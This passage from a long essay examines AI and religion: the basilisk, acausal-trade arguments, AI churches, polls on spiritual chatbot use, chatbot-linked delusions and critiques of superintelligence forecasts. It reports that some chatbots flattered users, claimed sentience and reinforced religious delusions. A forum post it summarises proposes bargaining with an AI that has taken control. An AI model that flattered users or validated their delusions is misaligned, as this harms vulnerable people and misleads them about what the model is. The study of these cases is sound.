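Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for about five years. Many outsiders took this as proof that he and the forum's members believed the argument. In 2014 he said he had never thought Roko's version could work. He said he had deleted the post because somebody might fix the argument, and because reading it could harm people and benefit nobody.

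His 2010 comment partly supports this account. In it, he already recommended accepting good bargains and ignoring blackmail. But he also wrote, in capital letters, that thinking about superintelligent blackmailers in detail was the only thing that could give them a motive, so outsiders had some reason to think he was alarmed. He later called removing the post "a huge mistake" because the ban made it famous.

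Few members seem to have believed Roko, but his idea distressed some people. His post mentioned someone at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, who had terrible nightmares about it. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of it.

### "The Hour I First Believed"

Scott Alexander, who had called for a superintelligent gardener in "Meditations on Moloch", used similar reasoning in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) to arrive at a much kinder god. He published it on 1 April and joked that atheists should speculate about God only on April Fools' Day, when they can say they were kidding. Part of the idea appears in an earlier suggestion, quoted in Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, that sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should adopt one compromise set of preferences.

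Alexander starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each.

Now suppose each player has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can propose a deal to the simulation, see that the other player would accept and keep it, and then cooperate. They reach an agreement without exchanging a message. Alexander calls this acausal trade, because neither player causes the other to do anything.

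Superintelligences could go further and merge their goals. If one wants paper clips, the other wants thumbtacks, and both calculate that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can rewrite themselves as a single machine that wants a 60–40 mixture. This avoids the losses of a war and lets them use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

Alexander uses a puzzle about a coin to explain why strong machines might be generous to weak ones. God, who predicts perfectly, tells you that he tossed a coin, it landed heads, and he would like $5. Had it landed tails, he would have paid you $1 million, but only if he had predicted that you would give him the $5 on heads. Most people would refuse. But before the toss, being someone who pays is worth an average of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5, or $499,997.50. In the same way, a powerful machine might share with weaker ones because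 it could have been one of them.

The full argument is roughly this:

1. Every logically consistent universe exists, and simpler universes exist "more" than complicated ones. Alexander takes this from Tegmark.
2. In many of these universes, a superintelligence gains complete control.
3. Each one can work out which others exist and what bargains they would accept.
4. All of them do better by adopting one shared set of values than by staying out.
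5. They count the wishes of weak members as well as strong ones, so the shared goal is the greatest total satisfaction for everybody.
6. Utilitarians regard that goal as the moral law. The merged superintelligences therefore act like a single God who follows it.

This God would know what happens on Earth by simulating it. It would care about people partly because altruistic species built some of its members, and partly because people may one day build another member. It could reward a good person by running a thousand copies of him and letting them live on past the moment he died. Alexander compares this to the basilisk, but his God asks people only to be good.

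### The premises that carry the argument

Nearly all the parties to the bargain exist only if the first premise is true. If it is false, superintelligences might still trade with others far away in our own universe, but the bargain would not span all possible worlds. Nobody has observed another universe, and it isn't clear what it means for one universe to exist "more" than another. The simplicity of a universe also depends on the language used to describe it, so two machines using different languages could calculate different averages and think they had joined different pacts.

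Curtis Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, rejects this premise because we don't understand consciousness well enough to say that everything is mathematics. He mostly criticizes the third premise. He argues that a perfect simulation of a universe would itself be a real universe, and since Alexander says that real universes can't communicate, the machine could not observe its own simulation. The objection is weak, because Alexander rules out contact only between separate universes, and a machine can read the results of a program it is running.

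Heinen's other, stronger objection is that an imperfect simulation would drift away from the universe it was meant to copy, and the machine could not check it against the original. A simpler machine would also struggle to simulate a more complex one. Wolpert's proof that two devices can't both predict everything about each other gives the objection some support.

A bargain may not need perfect prediction, though. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed that two programs that can read each other's code can each prove that the other will cooperate, without simulating it. But a superintelligence doesn't have the code of a machine in another universe, and would have to deduce it from first principles for an immense number of universes.

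The fifth premise makes Alexander's God good. A machine that already knows it is powerful is like the player who knows the coin landed heads, and it may keep its $5. The pact also serves whatever its members want. If 99 per cent of them wanted paper clips, the shared goal would be mostly paper clips, even if none of those machines could feel anything. Utilitarians usually care about the welfare of beings who can feel, so they would not regard that goal as the moral law.

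The reward after death also assumes that identical copies share a single consciousness. Otherwise, the copies might have happy lives while the original died. One of Alexander's readers objected that, under this assumption, an exact replica of you on the Moon would instantly make you half as conscious on Earth.

If the merger took place, it would remove one weakness of the basilisk, because machines with opposite aims would share a single policy and their threats would no longer cancel out. But Alexander calls the merged entity all-powerful while admitting that it has no direct power in a universe where no superintelligence has joined, which so far includes ours.

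A later forum post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a more modest bargain. People who succeed in building a safe AI would simulate worlds in which an AI had taken over, and reward the simulated AIs that let humanity live. A real AI that had seized power could not rule out being in one of these simulations. If it had a billion planets to use, leaving people the Earth would mean giving up only a billionth of them, so a very small chance of a reward might be enough to persuade it. But people who already had a safe AI would gain nothing in their own world by running the simulations, just as the basilisk would gain nothing by torturing anyone. An AI that expected them not to run the simulations would have no reason to spare the Earth.

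## People who already treat AI as divine

People who have brought religious questions or feelings to existing machines far outnumber the few who seem to have changed their lives because of a bargain with a future superintelligence.

Someone who asks a chatbot what a psalm means is looking for guidance, as they might in a library. Reverence means regarding the machine as sacred or as a higher being. Worship means acting on that reverence, for example by praying to the machine, making sacrifices for it or obeying it as one would a god. News reports often fail to distinguish between guidance, reverence and worship. There is plenty of evidence that people seek guidance from AI, much less evidence that they revere it, and very little that they worship it.

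### Churches and movements

Anthony Levandowski, who helped start Google's self-driving car project, registered Way of the Future as a religious corporation in California in 2015. According to *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024), the organization's mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping it. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that this god would not make lightning or cause hurricanes. But if something was a billion times smarter than the smartest human, he asked, "what else are you going to call it?"

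At the start of 2017 the church had no building, liturgy or website, and its tax records showed no income, spending or activities. Levandowski drafted its bylaws that May, making himself leader until he resigned or died. The day before, Uber, his new employer, had threatened to fire him for not cooperating in a lawsuit over files that Google accused him of taking. He had registered the church well before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have been his original reason for starting it, but the timing made reporters suspicious. An Uber executive told *Forbes* that he hadn't known he had a role in the church.

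The church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). The news came out only in February 2021, so many accounts give that year. Way of the Future gave its whole balance of $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. As Valentino notes, that money had been in the bank since 2017. Way of the Future probably had no active congregation, since a church with one would have collected donations or paid bills in those years.

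Levandowski announced a revival in November 2023. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Epstein, he spoke of "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and that might guide people as a god would. He said a couple of thousand people had joined him. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) and other reports repeated the number, but Levandowski was its source.

A year later, Valentino could find no trace of these people online except a Reddit group with 342 members, which may have no connection with Levandowski. The group posted a weekly prayer. One prayer came from a published conversation between AI models and included the line "I am the ghost in the machine, the daemon in the circuit". The moderator declined an interview, saying "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" did not mean his press team. He may have been obeying a machine, or he may equally have been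 joking.

The American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and her wife Bina founded Terasem in the early 2000s, partly on the model of Earthseed, an invented religion in Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower* (1993). One of Terasem's four principles is that God is technological, which Rothblatt takes to mean that people are gradually making God through technology. Terasem also runs a website, LifeNaut, where people store photographs, writings and answers to questions in the hope that future software will rebuild their personalities. It has reported tens of thousands of accounts, but these are free, and people can open one without sharing Terasem's beliefs.

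Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who once worked for the European Space Agency, runs the Turing Church. *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) counts it among the new religious movements focused on AI. Like Tipler, Prisco hopes that future minds will bring back the dead. His church is mainly a blog, a mailing list and an online discussion group, and its readers can belong to any other religion or none.

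Theta Noir, a collective that the filmmaker Mika Johnson helped start around 2020, produces music, images and rituals to welcome a coming superintelligence it calls MENA. No reliable count of its followers seems to exist, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of it is a religion and how much is an art project.

All four groups place their main hopes in a machine or technology that does not exist yet. On the available evidence, the number of people who regularly take part in organised worship of AI is probably in the hundreds at most, and could be close to zero.

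### Asking AI for spiritual guidance

Far more people use ordinary chatbots for religious purposes. In September 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and the polling company Ipsos reported that 11 per cent of AI users had sought spiritual guidance from AI, and that 6 per cent currently did so. In the same poll, 13 per cent had used AI to write prayers and 15 per cent to study scripture. At least some of those who studied scripture therefore didn't count this as spiritual guidance, and presumably used AI as a reference book. People who ask AI for a prayer also normally mean to say it to God.

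NPR pointed out that Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists together make up about 6 per cent of Americans. The comparison is a little misleading, because the poll's 6 per cent is a share of AI users. If two-thirds of adults used AI, 6 per cent of users would be 4 per cent of all adults. That is still about ten million people, far more than Levandowski has ever claimed.

People who use AI for company are more likely to discuss such subjects with it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in North Carolina, surveyed about 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Among those who used AI companions, 26 per cent had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with one, which would include an atheist who discussed free will. Slightly more, 30 per cent, had used one to help with legal matters.

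*AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), a report by Barna, an American firm that studies Christianity, found that 48 per cent of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but 83 per cent worried that it would misinterpret scripture. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31 per cent must have held both views. They seem to regard AI as a useful but fallible adviser, since people who thought a chatbot was divine would be unlikely to worry about its reading of the Bible.

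Barna also asked 1,514 American adults in November 2025 whether spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor". According to Christianity Daily, 30 per cent agreed, as did 34 per cent of practising Christians and about 40 per cent of younger adults. Someone who trusts neither AI nor pastors could also agree. Barna did the research with Gloo, a technology company that sells AI products to churches and so has an interest in the result.

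In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans, 73 per cent said AI should play no part in advising people about belief in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Respondents were more willing to let AI forecast the weather or help to develop medicines.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

Some people use religious language about software without asking it anything. Singler studied tweets containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". People used it when a social network showed them something they liked, when their own posts spread widely, or when an app offered them good work. One traveller used it after finding an empty row of seats on a long flight.

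Singler argues that such tweets show an implicitly religious way of thinking about AI. She takes this as evidence against the secularisation thesis, which predicts that religion will fade as knowledge and technology advance. But many atheists say "thank God" without meaning it religiously, so somebody would have to interview the writers to learn whether they felt any reverence.

The phrase is better evidence of how people experience power. A delivery driver whose app stops offering him jobs often can't find out why, and may have nobody to appeal to. The app has a small amount of the unanswerable power over him that Colossus has over everyone. The Romans thanked Fortuna, their goddess of luck, without supposing she was wise or fair, and people on social media seem to think of the algorithm in a similar way. They can think of it this way even if it isn't intelligent, as long as it is hard to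 predict and controls something they want.

### Users who believed a chatbot was divine

The clearest cases of reverence are also the most troubling, because many of the people involved were ill. In May 2025 Miles Klee of *Rolling Stone* interviewed an American teacher whose partner had started using ChatGPT to organise his day. Within weeks her partner was telling her that he had made the chatbot self-aware and that it was teaching him to talk to God. Sometimes he said the chatbot was God, and later he said he was God himself.

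*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who reported psychological harm. One user came to see the chatbot as all-knowing and divine. Another discussed new discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

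A third user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, and it supplied one that described a "holy, and untamed" female being. The user pasted the message into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The ritual worked because a chatbot will usually play a character described to it at the start of a conversation.

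The chatbots implied that they had feelings or were conscious in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5 per cent. They were more than twice as likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user treated them as a person. These figures are approximate, because an AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority view on only 78 per cent of a test sample.

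So the chatbot flatters the user as much as it promotes itself, and the user often ends up in the role of prophet or god. A survey by psychiatrists at King's College London, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this. It examined 185 reports of harm that a support group had collected from users, relatives and friends. The psychiatrists judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in 58 of these the person had grandiose beliefs, such as having a special power or mission.

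Among those 102 people, 47 believed that the AI was conscious, 18 had religious beliefs connected with the delusion, and 17 had mystical beliefs about technology. These groups may overlap. People can believe that an AI is conscious, as they believe dogs are, without believing it is divine. No category was specifically for people who thought the chatbot was a god, but they would probably fall under religion or mysticism, so there were probably no more than 35 of them, and perhaps far fewer.

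These reports can't show how common such delusions are, because people chose to send them in, nobody checked the diagnoses, and about 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by early 2026. They also can't show that chatbots caused the delusions, since people who are becoming ill may start using chatbots heavily. Morrin and colleagues note that many cases began in mid-2025. In April 2025, OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable, and it also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. Both changes could have made delusions worse, but the number of users was also growing.

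People had delusions about machines long before computers. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a distant "influencing machine" was controlling them. Those patients had to imagine what the machine did, but a chatbot answers at any hour and may agree with them. Raters in the King's College study found that chatbots had supported the beliefs of 50 of the 102 people with delusions.

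One death came close to a religious sacrifice. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent? (2026)* describes a man in Belgium who died by suicide in 2023 after talking at length with a chatbot called Eliza. He was in despair about climate change and offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity and the planet through AI. People have made such bargains with gods for thousands of years, though the chatbot had no means of doing what he asked. Musk's forecast that somebody will worship an AI may already have come true in a few cases like this, without any superintelligence.

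Some users also try to spread what they have found. In September 2025 Adele Lopez described on the forum LessWrong how people were posting manifestos written with chatbots, many of them about spirals, awakening and AI rights. The posts included prompts meant to produce the same personality in other people's chatbots. This is a kind of missionary work, aimed at chatbots as well as people. Lopez collected her examples from public posts, so it is hard to know how many of the writers were sincere rather than playing a game.

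### Experiments on religion and machines

In 2023 Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright published eight experiments with 2,462 people in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, testing whether belief in God affects how people treat AI. They led some participants to think about God and others to think about something else, then offered them recommendations from a person or an AI. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to investment funds and dental treatment. Those who had thought about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice and relied less on the human's.

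Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God made participants feel small, which reminded them that people make mistakes, so they favored human advisers less. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for this. If their explanation is right, the participants only thought less of the human advisers and did not treat the machine as godlike.

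The finding may not hold up. Don Moore, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and five colleagues challenged it in the same journal in 2024. Other experiments that remind people of religion have a poor record of replication. In 2015, for example, Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough could not reproduce a famous result in which religious words made people more generous. Karataş and Cutright also reported, from data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, that people in more religious countries used automated financial advice more. But countries differ in so many other ways that this adds little support for the finding.

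In 2023, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied the opposite effect, whether automation makes people less religious. They used four datasets covering more than three million people. Countries, American cities and individuals more exposed to robots and AI tended to lose more of their religion in the early twenty-first century, even after the researchers accounted for national wealth and other new technology, such as telecommunications. In an experiment, people who read about advances in AI reported weaker religious conviction than people who read about other scientific advances.

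The researchers suggest that people value gods partly for help with problems beyond human power, and that they need less of this help if machines can solve those problems. The large datasets can't prove this, because robots arrive along with education, city life and many other things that may weaken religion, and it is hard to account for them all. The experiment is better evidence of a cause, but it measured only what people said shortly after reading a text, and the effect may not last.

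The two studies don't contradict each other. A brief thought of God might make people more open to a machine's advice even if years of working with machines made them less religious. Jackson's result also wouldn't mean that people transfer their devotion to AI. Farmers who install irrigation may pray less for rain without coming to see the technology as divine.

Worshippers may even think less of a religious service if a machine leads it. In another study from 2023, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues had visitors to a Taoist temple in Singapore hear a sermon from either a robot or a human. Those who heard the robot found the preacher less credible and donated less. Jay Cooper, a pastor in Texas who had ChatGPT write a Sunday service in 2023, told Valentino that the result "lacked soul". A preacher is supposed to believe what he preaches, and listeners have little reason to think a robot does.

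### Spiritual writing by AI models

AI models also produce religious or mystical text without being asked. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with almost no instructions, they nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness, and then to gratitude and the unity of all things. By the thirtieth message, many pairs were exchanging Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript.

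Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. It also occurred in about 13 per cent of some longer automated tests, in which the model was supposed to be doing something else. Anthropic reported that the conversations drew on themes from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but rarely mentioned supernatural beings, so the two copies were not worshipping anything or presenting themselves as gods.

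In 2025, Scott Alexander suggested a simple explanation for why two copies of Claude often turn to spiritual themes when they talk to each other. Claude may have a slight tendency to talk like a kindly person interested in meditation. In an ordinary conversation, the human keeps changing the subject, but when two copies talk, both have the same tendency and each reply builds on the last. If every message made the spiritual theme 10 per cent stronger, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages (1.1^30). This would account for the pattern without any spiritual experience, though it doesn't explain the original tendency. Claude learned from human writing, which contains a great deal of mysticism, and Anthropic also trained it to be warm and open-minded.

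People can then adopt what the models write. The prayer on the Way of the Future Reddit page came from Infinite Backrooms, a website where the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey published long conversations between copies of an earlier Claude model. The text was not written as a prayer, but it became one when a group of people decided to use it that way.

In early 2026, AI agents appeared to found a religion. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, had opened Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use its owner's computer and accounts. Within days, agents were posting about the Church of Molt, also called Crustafarianism. One owner said his agent had invented it while he slept, built a website for it and started to recruit other agents as prophets.

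The religion's five tenets are mostly about how an agent operates. One is that memory is sacred. An OpenClaw agent forgets a conversation when it ends unless it has saved notes in a file, so how well it works depends heavily on looking after that file. Another tenet is that the heartbeat is prayer. "Heartbeat" is OpenClaw's name for the signal that regularly starts the agent up to check for things to do. The lobsters and moulting shells come from OpenClaw's mascot, which began as a human pun on "Claude". The scripture also parodied the opening of John's Gospel, replacing the Word with the prompt.

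Crustafarianism has no machine god who knows everything or rules the world. It is a fairly witty imitation of a religion, as one would expect from models trained on many scriptures and internet jokes. The agents' posts don't show that any of them believed in it, because a model can write a creed without believing it.

It isn't clear how much of the scripture the agents wrote on their own. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each, and that the site couldn't check whether a post came from an agent or a person. Owners could have told their agents to start a religion, or written the scripture themselves.

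## Whether the machine god is religion in technical language

The agents on Moltbook called their creed a religion. People who predict a superintelligence usually call their prediction a forecast, but some critics think they also have a religion, without realizing it. These critics say that engineers who stopped believing in God still wanted eternal life and a perfect world, so they imagined new versions of heaven, resurrection and the last days, brought about by computers. If they are right, the forecast appeals to people because of an old hope, regardless of what researchers have found out about machines.

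Critics can draw on many quotations from people in the AI field. In May 2026 the head of an AI company told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that people in San Francisco were "matter-of-factly" saying they wanted to build a machine God, and that they weren't joking (quoted in Creative Good, 2026). The National Catholic Reporter quotes Mark Zuckerberg's complaint that people who talk about building one true AI seem to think they're "creating God or something". It also quotes Max Tegmark, who compared leading figures in the field to prophets, each explaining that AI is so dangerous that only he can be trusted to build it.

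Religious words alone are weak evidence that an idea is religious. Physicists have put up with the name "God particle" for the Higgs boson since 1993 without regarding the particle as divine. The better arguments that the machine god is a religious idea compare the beliefs of people who predict it with religious beliefs.

### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci, who likened fictional robots to Otto's idea of the holy, made the most detailed comparison. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean a set of beliefs found mainly in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. He matches them with those in ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, which prophesy that God will soon defeat evil and set up a new kingdom.

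| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, software against hardware |
| Present misery | Good people suffer under evil powers | Brains learn slowly, forget and die |
| A coming break | God steps in soon | Machine intelligence overtakes people soon |
| New bodies | God gives the saved glorified bodies | People copy their minds into machines |
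| A perfected realm | A kingdom free of evil | A thinking universe of machines and uploaded minds |

The order of events is similar too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces the old world. Moravec expects robots to keep people in comfort for a while before machine life replaces biological life. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) regard this parallel as an obvious sign of influence. Moravec and Kurzweil also both expect future computers to bring back the dead. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers, hoping that an AI will one day use them to recreate him.

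Geraci's best evidence that religion shaped these beliefs comes from Japan. In Shinto, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured things. When Japanese factories began installing robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for the robots and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. Writers of popular books about Japanese robots also mention religion, but Geraci says religious impulses don't necessarily drive them the way they drive Moravec and Kurzweil.

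However, one of the most extravagant recent forecasts comes from Japan, where only about 1 per cent of people are Christians. Masayoshi Son, founder of the investment company SoftBank, said in 2024 that he was born to bring about an artificial superintelligence ten thousand times as clever as people. Geraci (2024) notes in *Religion among Robots* that the American version of the idea has spread abroad, which may explain Son's forecast. But if the idea appeals so easily to people with no Christian upbringing, it may not depend on Christianity.

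The match is also imperfect. Christians traditionally hope for the resurrection of the body, while Kurzweil thinks that a virtual body will often be enough. Geraci himself points out that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The pattern also fits some warnings about climate change, as well as Marxism, with its alienated workers, revolution and classless society. A pattern that fits so many things is weak evidence of borrowing in any one case, and a warning that fits it can still be about something real, as climate change is.

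Geraci uses a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge to explain why atheists would want such a story. They argued that people trade for what they lack, and that because no human being can supply immortality, people invented gods who could. Someone who no longer trusts gods to provide it might turn to science instead, given its successes in the twentieth century. Geraci admits that nobody can prove this theory of how religion began. He also says he neither supports nor rejects hopes of immortality, new or old.

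### Krüger and the TESCREAL thesis

In *Virtual Immortality* (published in German in 2004 and in English in 2021), the German scholar of religion Oliver Krüger traces these ideas to Enlightenment thinking about progress, theories of evolution and worries about entropy, as well as to Christian hopes and Teilhard. The French philosopher Condorcet, a critic of the Church, predicted in the 1790s that human life would lengthen indefinitely. Krüger describes the religious parallels without calling the movement a religion.

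Krüger also borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's phrase "Promethean shame" for the inferiority people feel beside the perfect things they have made. This helps explain why someone would want to become a machine, which a simple fear of death doesn't. He also calls the future a "very profitable resource". A company can sell a promise about 2045 today, nineteen years before customers can find out whether it was kept.

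The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a less flattering account of the idea's origins. In a 2024 article they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to remaking human beings with technology, and often to spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can per dollar, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

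Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a goal, and that they inherited from eugenics the habit of ranking people by intelligence and planning to improve the human stock. The British biologist Julian Huxley is an important link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of the Eugenics Society. He also wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*.

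A claim can still be true if its origins are bad, though. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also worked out statistical correlation, which scientists use every day. The acronym TESCREAL also groups bitter opponents together, since Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop the machines that others it covers are trying to build. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but nobody can fully test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems for defined tasks.

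Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI leaves out race and colonialism. Geraci called the criticism powerful and published it in his own symposium.

The TESCREAL label has since spread to the religious right. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, Sammons (2026) calls the movement a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Secular critics treat the movement's resemblance to Christianity as a reason for suspicion. As a Catholic, Sammons can hardly share that reasoning, and objects instead that the movement is an imitation.

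### Prophecy as a claim to power

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, asks who gains from the belief that superintelligence is coming. He describes a story that the heads of AI companies tell, in which superintelligence is inevitable and could destroy humanity, and somebody careless will build it unless somebody responsible builds it first. In his account, these executives present themselves as the responsible ones, who therefore need a great deal of money and very little interference.

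O'Sullivan adds that the promised date tends to stay between five and twenty years away, close enough to justify investment now but too far off for anyone to have to answer for the forecast. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect the warehouse workers whom software already times and fires, and the moderators who look at violent images all day to train filters. He compares the theorists of superintelligence to medieval theologians, who reasoned brilliantly and intricately about something that didn't exist, but he concedes that the theorists clarified questions about control, which later helped policymakers.

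O'Sullivan's strongest example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. A company that believed its own warnings had reason to value a board able to restrain its chief executive. O'Sullivan concludes that profit came first, which is persuasive for that episode.

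This explanation fits other forecasters badly. Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky have called for bans that would take power away from the companies. The warnings have attracted regulators as well as investors. O'Sullivan himself mentions an American order, since revoked, that required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and a British taskforce on extreme risks.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments that tested part of the distraction claim. Some of the more than 10,000 participants, in the United States and Britain, read about AI as a threat to human survival. Those readers worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Governments with limited staff and budgets might still neglect one problem for the other, a possibility the experiments didn't examine.

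*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also calls talk of extinction an ideological distraction, but it relies on the technical claim that the models of the time were narrow artefacts without the properties that would make a catastrophe plausible. Within a year, models of the same general kind were proving open conjectures. Critics can be right about whose interests a belief serves even if they are wrong about what the technology can do.

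### Whether the forecasts behave like prophecies

Other people's belief in a forecast can be weaker evidence for it when the forecast shares a structure with religion, although the shared structure doesn't make the forecast false. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true and then learns that many clever people believe it. If those people had an 80 per cent chance of believing it if it were true and a 10 per cent chance if it were false, the probability rises to 67 per cent. If they grew up with stories of salvation and had a 60 per cent chance of believing it even if it were false, the probability rises only to 25 per cent.

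On these invented numbers, the charge removes most of the support that comes from popularity, but it doesn't push the chance below 20 per cent. It also doesn't affect evidence from the machines themselves. For example, whether a machine's proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the programmer who built the prover hopes to live for ever.

Defenders of the forecasts also say that, unlike most prophecies, they can be checked. In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, under written rules that include two-hour interviews. But Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, points out that definitions of artificial general intelligence range from matching people at economically useful tasks to creating a new form of life. If a forecast doesn't specify a definition, its author can later choose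 one that makes it true.

Kahn (2026) argues in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* that Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 is a vision of paradise, not economics. It could be both. If people still need wages to pay the rent in 2036, Musk will have been wrong, even if his reasons were religious.

Setting a date doesn't separate science from religion either. The American preacher William Miller and his followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them concluded that the date was right but the event had happened in heaven. How people respond when a prediction fails is therefore a better test than whether they set a date. Yudkowsky withdrew his early date for the singularity, as a forecaster should. Altman's announcement that the singularity has already begun is closer to what some of Miller's followers did,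 because he keeps the word "singularity" but drops most of what Vinge meant by it.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found no tendency for people to choose a date just before they could expect to die, as they might if the hope of being rescued influenced their predictions. But more than a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, much as O'Sullivan complains.

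Many forecasters also dread what they predict. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* describes one set of beliefs that leads some people to expect the end of death and others the end of civilisation. Revelation also predicts disaster, with plagues that kill a third of humanity, but it promises that the faithful will be saved. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built by present methods to kill everyone, including people who believed him. His belief is hard to explain if people accept the forecast because it comforts them.

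Motives vary among the builders as well. An employee of a leading AI company, whose essay appears in TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), denies that colleagues are making an idol to replace a God they miss. The employee says they wanted absorbing work, and it happened to lead them to old questions about what people are and what comes after them. Both insiders and critics who have never met the builders may misjudge their motives.

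### What the charge damages

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, scientists release the energy of the atom, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on the world's cities, and the survivors found a peaceful world state. The plot follows the pattern of the Book of Revelation, in which a corrupt age ends in catastrophe and a perfected realm follows. Atomic bombs were first used in 1945, but the world state never formed. A critic who dismissed the whole novel in 1914 as Revelation retold with physics would have been right to reject the world state, but would also have rejected a correct prediction about atomic bombs.

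Forecasts about AI divide in a similar way. The charge of being religion in technical language most weakens claims that rest on little except hope. One is that progress towards a thinking universe is certain, which Kurzweil asserts as a law, much as a prophet asserts God's plan. Another is that the result will be good. Geraci notes that Moravec and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis regard the replacement of biological life as morally right as well as inevitable. The belief that copying a person's mind would save that person also looks weaker given how much its supporters want it to be true.

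The charge has little bearing on questions that someone without religious motives could investigate, such as whether research gets harder faster than AI adds researchers, or whether a very intelligent machine can have terrible goals. O'Sullivan's version weakens a separate claim, that the people building superintelligence are the right people to control it. If the danger is real, that is an argument for regulating them more strictly.

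### Why a made thing could not be God

Religious critics have a different complaint. They think God exists, and that no machine could be God. The classical argument for this comes from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who observed that someone can know what a phoenix is without knowing whether there are any. In the same way, a complete blueprint of a superintelligence wouldn't reveal whether anybody had built one. The argument continues roughly like this:

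1. If a thing's nature doesn't explain why it exists, something else must cause it to exist.
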